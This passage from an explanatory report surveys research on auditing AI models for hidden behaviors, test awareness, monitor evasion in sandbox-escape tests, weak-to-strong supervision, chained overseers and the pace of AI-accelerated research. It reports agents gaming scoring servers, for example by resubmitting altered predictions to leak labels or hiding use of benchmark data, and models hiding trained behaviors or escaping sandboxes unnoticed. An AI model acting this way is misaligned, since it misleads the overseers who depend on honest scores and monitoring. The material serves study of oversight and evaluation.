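Anthropic later helped others study the problem by rebuilding the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. The first stage of training used invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models. The rebuilt model also pursued the objective in unfamiliar situations, and automated questioning failed to reveal that objective.

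Methods from the game have since informed audits of models that companies release. In one method, an auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it doesn't mention when it answers as an assistant.

Auditing a single model can't show how often audits succeed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit the behavior when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

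With ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to 58% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the suspect to continue. Tools for examining the inside of the network did worse, and one that pushed the suspect toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. Some tools turned up useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misread.

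Results varied widely around the average. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator found a behavior related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool also helped much less with models that had learned their behavior from example conversations than with models that had read descriptions of it. Students in distillation learn from examples, so 58% may be too optimistic for an inherited trait. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

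In other tests in 2026, outside auditors seldom detected a planted loyalty to a particular person, even when they knew whom to suspect.

The *AuditBench* investigator also knew that there was something to find. A company checking a successor doesn't, so it has to decide what a clean report is worth. Suppose that 5% of successors have a harmful inherited trait, that an audit detects it 58% of the time, and that it wrongly accuses a sound model 10% of the time. The last figure is a guess, but it isn't an outlandish one. The chance that a model with a clean report still has the trait is

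$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.42}{0.05 \times 0.42 + 0.95 \times 0.90} \approx 2.4\%$$

The audit roughly halves the risk. But a model that fails it would have only about a 23% chance of having the trait, so most alarms would be false. The developer would need a way to investigate them further, and might be tempted to start ignoring them.

### Models that suspect a test

An audit is less informative if the model can tell that it is being audited. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's recent tests. In one, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

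A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but if it does, a developer learns little about real use from those cases. At that rate, only 20 of 500 test cases would be free of visible suspicion. If the model behaved well in all 20, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in seven such cases. Even that conclusion assumes that the 20 cases are typical of real use and that the model had no unstated suspicions in them.

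Anthropic has also looked inside the network for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the results. In 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked an internal recognition of the test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers can't correct the audit results without knowing the size of the error.

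Developers also commonly have a second AI model monitor a model's actions and written reasoning, but the written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, describes a test of how hard a math problem models can solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the test had managed only six-minute problems.

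The same technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The tested version refused to try in 64% of the runs, even though its safeguards were switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. The report concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

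A model's activations might reveal more than its words do. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. When Claude completed a rhyming couplet, for example, the translation showed that it had planned to end on "rabbit" before writing the word. A tool like this might detect a preference for owls that the model never mentions.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from mainly seeking a full explanation of how neural networks work to research that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons, including a growing need to investigate incidents of unwanted behavior and a concern that reading models' outputs will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing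 it down. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

A translation that mentions a hidden aim is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that there is no such aim, since the tool may have missed it. To establish that a successor inherited no harmful traits, an overseer would need something closer to the full explanation, or a precise list of the traits to rule out and a reliable test for each.

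### More than one handover

Each subliminal learning experiment in this section covers a single transfer from one model to another, and most use small models. Zhao and Zhong leave the most capable commercial models to future work. None of these experiments follows such a model through many generations, with each directing the training of the next, so they can't show whether an inherited trait would fade or build up over a long chain.

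A trait need not fade as it passes through successive models, even though students usually get a weaker version of it than their teachers had. In the toy model with two weights, the first student has *p* = 0.5 and an output of 1. If that student teaches another copy of the original model, the new student also has to reach an output of 1, so it also ends up with *p* = 0.5. The preference for owls falls by half in the first student and then stays the same in every later generation.

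## AI systems that research how to supervise stronger AI

Looking for hidden traits in a successor takes skill, and people will find it harder as models become more capable than they are. A widely discussed plan is to give much of this work to AI. People first make sure that they can trust one model. That model helps them supervise and test a slightly more capable one, which then helps with the next. Like a proof by induction, the plan needs a trustworthy first model and a reason to think that each model can check its successor well enough to hand the checking over to it.

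According to *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, OpenAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to start with an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that studies how to align other AI systems. OpenAI would train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help evaluate the work. The company would then search automatically for bad behavior, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models.

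*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plan would continue. Agent N and a team of people study Agent N+1 and estimate the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. If the chance is low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do less of the research at each step. The assessment of Agent N+1 also has to cover whether anyone will be able to check its research, because the assessment of Agent N+2 will depend on that research.

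### Weak-to-strong supervision

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study part of this plan with ordinary models. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and a strong model for the future AI:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to some task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
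3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%, and the large model trained on the weak model's labels gets 75%. The PGR is then 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model trained on the weak model's labels did no better than the weak model.

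A large student model can do better than the weak teacher whose labels it copies because it has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, and the labels mostly need to show it which task to do. If a weak model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and makes scattered mistakes, "is this review positive?" will still fit its labels better than any other simple rule. If the weak model instead marks every review containing the word "not" as negative, the student can easily learn that rule too.

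Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students typically recovered about half the gap. The researchers then added a training term that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. When EleutherAI repeated the work with open models, the confidence term was the only variation that showed possible signs of helping consistently.

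The results were much worse for reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to align chatbots.

More labels don't necessarily help. With unlimited examples, a student that only fits the labels would copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes, and the PGR would be 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that in large experiments, too, the benefit eventually collapsed as the number of teacher-labeled examples grew.

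Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, in which each model labels examples for a slightly larger one. On chess puzzles this recovered more of the gap than going straight from the smallest model to the largest. In early experiments it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

Part of the benefit comes from differences between the two models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports 180 training runs with small open models. The weak teachers averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students they taught 82.5%, and students trained on correct answers 86.3%, which works out to a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.46. Gains were larger when teacher and student made different mistakes. On questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on correct answers got wrong, the teacher's student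 was right 42% of the time, so the teacher had passed on some knowledge as well as bringing out what the student already knew.

Burns and colleagues point out two reasons supervising a superhuman model could be harder. Their strong models learned from text that includes many examples of people doing these tasks well, but there may be no such examples of superhuman work. Future models will also contain a lot of knowledge about how people think, so predicting what a human supervisor would say may be easier for them than giving the right answer.

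### Agents that worked on the problem themselves

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do research on weak-to-strong supervision. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the PGR for two small open models, a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

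Each agent had its own workspace, could read the others' findings and copy their code, and could send predictions to a scoring server as often as it liked. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The agents then chose their own ideas, designed the experiments and decided what to try next.

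This freedom helped. When the researchers prescribed a fixed series of steps, the agents went straight to full training runs instead of first testing an idea with little compute, and did worse. The different starting directions helped too, because without them the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total for about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. But the agents cost only $22 an hour, so it is easy to give them more hours.

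One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, shows the student the same two answers in both orders. If the student gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better, it should give that answer the same chance when it comes second. The method favors changes that make the student both confident and consistent, without needing any correct labels. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have.

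The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the programs against tests instead of having the student judge them.
- Some changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted, so that a rise or fall in the score revealed the correct label.
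- Some trained many copies with different random numbers, kept whichever scored best, and built on it.

The researchers had predicted none of this cheating, and when they tried to block it, the agents found other ways. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

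Even without cheating, 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could use the test score to guide their search. Results on new kinds of data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, with the coding score about twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on math but made coding results worse.

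Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's normal training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the one described in the technical report had scored 0.78, so the researchers may never have tested the 0.97 method at that scale. The method they did test relied on Sonnet 4's own preferences between the answers, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped.

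People still chose a problem with a single numerical score, built the datasets, wrote the scoring system, provided working code for earlier methods, suggested the starting directions and looked for cheating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human role in the project. This understates the importance of the scoring system, since a carelessly written one would have rewarded the agent that ignored its teacher. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

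### Chains of overseers

The students in these experiments weren't trying to get anything past their teachers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a contest. A Guard, usually the weaker AI, tries to stop a Houdini, usually the stronger one, from escaping its control. They rate both players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard has rating *E*<sub>*G*</sub> and the Houdini *E*<sub>*H*</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

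$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard 400 points behind has one chance in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues relate a model's rating in each game to its general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They assume that the rating stays flat while the model is too weak to understand the game, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model can't play any better, as in tic-tac-toe. The slope can differ between the two roles, Guard and Houdini, and a game is promising for supervision if extra ability helps the Guard more.

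They had language models play four games and fitted lines to the results. From these they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminates players | Five villagers discuss and vote to find it | 13.5% |
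| Debate | Two debaters argue opposite sides | Judges which side is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program | Inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a company | Plays the company's monitor | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tosses a coin would be right half the time.

These figures already allow for a chain of overseers with the number of steps that works best. At each step, the Guard supervises a somewhat more capable Houdini, which then becomes the next Guard. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

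Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, because hiding something in this game is harder than finding it. Suppose also that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 800 points above the first Guard.

| Steps | Guard's rating compared with the Houdini's | Chance per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
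|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | Equal | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 ahead | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each added step is another chance to fail, so four steps work better than either one or eight. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues find that crossing the gap in a single step is best.

Results also varied between the games in ways the averages don't show. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped Houdinis more than Guards, but mainly because better Houdinis more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from more capable models were no harder to spot. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with ability while Houdinis hardly did, which is encouraging.

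These experiments are very different from supervising a real successor. The models acted out escape attempts because a prompt told them to, and they are now well over a year old. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains from them, but in a real chain, one failure could make the next more likely.

### How errors compound

The same multiplication applies to any property that a developer wants to preserve. If each generation keeps it with 99% probability, and failures are independent, the chance that it survives 100 generations is

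$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that small error rates in alignment techniques compound over successive generations of AI systems. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his example of a technique that is 99.9% accurate, whose chance of success falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 60% after 500. A 95% chance after 100 generations would require about 99.95% accuracy in each generation.

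The 37% figure assumes that handovers succeed or fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a developer uses the same alignment method every time, and there is a 99% chance that it always works and a 1% chance that it fails at the first handover. The property then has a 99% chance of surviving all 100 handovers, the same as its chance of surviving the first, because every handover depends on whether the same method works. In this case, 37% is too pessimistic.

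Several checks on the same successor are less reliable together if their mistakes have a common cause, just as a vote among von Neumann's three machines misses any error all three make. This may be a growing problem for AI overseers. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accurate models reach by chance.

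AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A developer who relies on a chain of closely related overseers could face this bias at every step.

Failures can also build on each other. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), a model repeatedly learned from itself. The researchers gave the model a harmful request with a harmless remark added, such as "Excellent", then trained it to respond the same way to the request alone. The updated model became the teacher for the next round. The original models had refused or safely answered all 20 requests used.

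On a separate set of harmful requests, one model's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94%, and another's rose from 31% to 97%. Their math and instruction-following scores held up, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the change. Some harmless requests that the researchers deliberately selected had the same effect, but randomly chosen ones did not.

Each round was a single small training update, so this isn't evidence about 100 generations of finished models. The researchers also report results from the stage of training where the models were most misaligned. Still, the result suggests that we shouldn't treat every round as an independent 1% risk, because many small changes in the same direction can together have an effect that none would have alone. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that save what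 they have learned. An agent can build new skills on an inaccurate summary, and the apparent success of those skills then makes the summary look right.

A developer can catch slow drift by comparing each model with the original instead of its predecessor, as *SAHOO* (2026) proposes. Suppose an alarm goes off only when a score falls by two points in one generation. If each model scores one point lower than the last, the alarm won't go off even after 50 generations. If each model were compared with the first one, it would go off at the second generation.

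Repairs make a big difference to the arithmetic. Suppose that a sound model has a 1% chance of producing a faulty successor, but that developers have a 20% chance of finding and fixing an existing fault at each handover. In the long run, the share of generations that are sound settles at

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.01} \approx 95\%$$

This is far better than 37%, even though the developers usually miss a fault the first time. But it assumes that a faulty model does no permanent harm in the meantime and doesn't make itself harder to fix. That assumption is reasonable for a model that writes clumsy code, but not for a scheming one.

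### Whether to delegate alignment research

The main argument for delegating alignment research to AI is that people can't do it fast enough. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, and that handing well-specified problems to AI would free people to work on vaguer ones. AI is already speeding up other AI research, so safety work could fall behind if people had to do all of it.

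An August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gives this argument more support. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each problem, the agents tried to improve results on several benchmarks at once. Methods were scored by a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero however well it did on the others.

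The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early test on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its scores on these ten problems close to the released version's, with only about 2,400 training examples.

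Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents usually tried well over a hundred methods for each problem.

This time the safeguards against cheating were stronger. A separate AI monitor read the code before each run, the agents had to describe their method before they saw its score, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. The researchers still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others tried to hide their use of benchmark data.

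Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute accept that agents can do such measurable work. They worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a good score on a deception benchmark means that a much more capable successor will be honest. They argue that even if no agent is scheming, the agents' research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe.

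Human researchers get such questions wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Some will be unfamiliar. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` where the model under test can see it, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Reviewers will also have much more research to check, and some of it may rely on arguments that nobody can follow.

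Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine when the studies may share assumptions. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a successor is scheming. Ten studies give reassuring results, each twice as likely if the successor is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, they multiply the odds in favor of safety by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they would always agree, they count as only one study, and the chance is still about 11%. Agents with the same weights are especially likely to share assumptions, and nobody may know which ones.

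Other sciences have recovered from widely shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an invisible medium, the aether, carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

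Chen and colleagues stick to problems where a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a method works. This seems a good reason to delegate those problems to AI systems now. But people must still decide which benchmarks matter, even if each generation of systems assesses the next.

Anthropic suggests that researchers could eventually delegate the fuzzier questions too, by using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge research that people can't judge well. The April agents could measure their progress because the researchers held the correct labels. Nobody has such labels for the fuzzier questions, so it would be hard to tell whether the training had worked. Debate and similar methods try to avoid this problem by dividing a hard question into easier ones. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the methods proposed so far don't specify how to combine the answers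 when they are uncertain and depend on each other.

They suggest first testing the agents on questions where someone knows the answer. An agent could work from the records of a research project that finished after the agent's training data ends, so that people can compare its conclusions with what actually happened. Non-experts could supervise agents on questions that only experts can judge, and experts could then grade the outcome. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses its own agents to look for them. Such tests would let developers measure the error rate for the kind of judgment they want to delegate, but only on questions that people can still settle.

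## Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development

The AI models that can do some alignment research also help AI companies with the rest of their research. If this makes the next model arrive sooner, people have less time to check it. A company could measure the speedup properly by having two similar teams build the same model, one with the latest AI and the other with last year's, but no company is likely to pay for that. Estimates therefore rely on ordinary records from a period when everyone got better tools at once and other things were changing too.

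### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

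METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI score, Anthropic's version of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. To include models that Anthropic never released, it used the day most employees got access to them.

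| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |

The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. Suppose a model family's score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 60% in one year and to 80% in the next. Progress is steady if the difficulty of the tasks rises evenly, but it is accelerating if the later tasks are much harder. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the public scores whether the pace barely changed or almost tripled.

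METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times what it was before.

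The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said these details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, since competitors could use a description of how a laboratory doubled its pace. But readers who accept the 80% are relying on METR's judgment, because the reasons for that figure were among the material Anthropic removed.

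METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

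### What Anthropic said in August

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company had publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR could read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

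METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of development due to AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed this threshold already. The estimates were too rough for anyone to show whether the true speedup was above or below twofold. Readers of the public version could not have known that the speedup was so close to the threshold.

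### What the company's own figures measure

Anthropic publishes several other figures about how much its models contribute:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Merged code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) |
| Staff estimates of their output, compared with having no AI | – | 4 times (March 2026) |
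| How often Claude proposed a better next step than a researcher who had taken a detour | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The code figures have since risen. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR still estimated a twofold speedup for October, so code output is a poor guide to the pace of research. Claude could write all the code without speeding up research if people still took as long to decide what they wanted and check the results.

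In a note for METR that some colleagues disagreed with, Thomas Kwa gave reasons why eight times as much code is worth much less than eight times as much research. AI may use more than twice as many lines to do the same thing, and people now ask for code they would never have bothered to write, which he guessed is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Suppose Claude's code is twice as long as necessary, so eight times the lines do four times as much. If half of that work is worth a tenth as much as normal code, the total value is 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 times the old amount.

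The staff estimate comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a May 2026 post about its own survey, METR said that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. In its May review, METR also criticized the sample size and wording of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and said the results gave little evidence about the overall risk. By October, employees were using emoji reactions to vote in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

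A controlled trial is normally better than a poll. Researchers can ask developers to submit their tasks, then decide at random which ones they may use AI for. But in a February 2026 update on such a trial, METR found that 30% to 50% of the developers were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Developers who expected the most from AI also tended not to take part. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, so its estimate of the speedup was likely too low.

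The comparison of next steps is more interesting because it tests judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

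Researchers had already gone wrong in all 129 cases, so beating them 64% of the time doesn't make Claude the better researcher. On another 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a fraction *f* of all decisions are bad moments like the original 129 and the rest are strong ones. Claude would then win overall only if

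$$0.64f + 0.20(1 - f) > 0.5$$

which requires *f* to be more than about 68%. Researchers who chose badly two times in three would not have got very far. The rise from 51% to 64% is still worth noticing, though Anthropic would learn more from a similar series for the strong moves.

Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced the figure. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from July staff records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous,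 but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The index covers much more of the company's work than a count of code does, but it measures who does the work, not how much sooner it gets done. Claude also supplied the ratings. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tend to favor models that resemble them, so people ought to rate a sample of the same tasks independently.

### Amdahl's law and human review

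When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the speed of the whole. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the original time goes to work that AI makes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a software change takes ten hours, nine to write and test it and one for a colleague to review it. If AI does the writing and testing twenty times faster, that part takes 27 minutes and the whole job takes 1.45 hours, which is about 6.9 times faster. Even if AI wrote and tested the code instantly, the review would still take an hour, so the whole job could be at most ten times faster.

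Review took up 10% of the time before and now takes up 69%, so the company may be strongly tempted to cut it. Doubling the AI's speed again would raise the overall speedup factor from 6.9 to 8.2, while halving the time people spend on review instead would raise it to 10.5. A manager can also cut review in an afternoon, whereas better AI may take months to build.

Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it goes into the company's code. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That makes it a useful addition to human review but not an adequate replacement.

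People can check only a tiny part of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. The protection this gives depends almost entirely on how well the system selects transcripts.

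### Research also needs compute

A researcher with ten times as many ideas still has to test them, and an experiment that AI sets up in an hour may run for a week. A common way to describe this treats research labor, *L*, and the compute for experiments, *C*, as inputs that can partly replace each other. One version, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed, is

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

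If compute stays the same, doubling the pace of AI development takes about 3.5 times as much labor (2<sup>1/0.55</sup>). Kwa also guessed 3.5, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates around 5. Anthropic had estimated about 40, roughly ten times the speed-up it was seeing at the time. Redwood Research considers that estimate much too high.

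Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets about 10, in three steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms come from labor and experiments. If both matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
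3. The easy ideas go first. After several months at the faster pace, each new idea takes more work than the last, which raises the figure to around ten.

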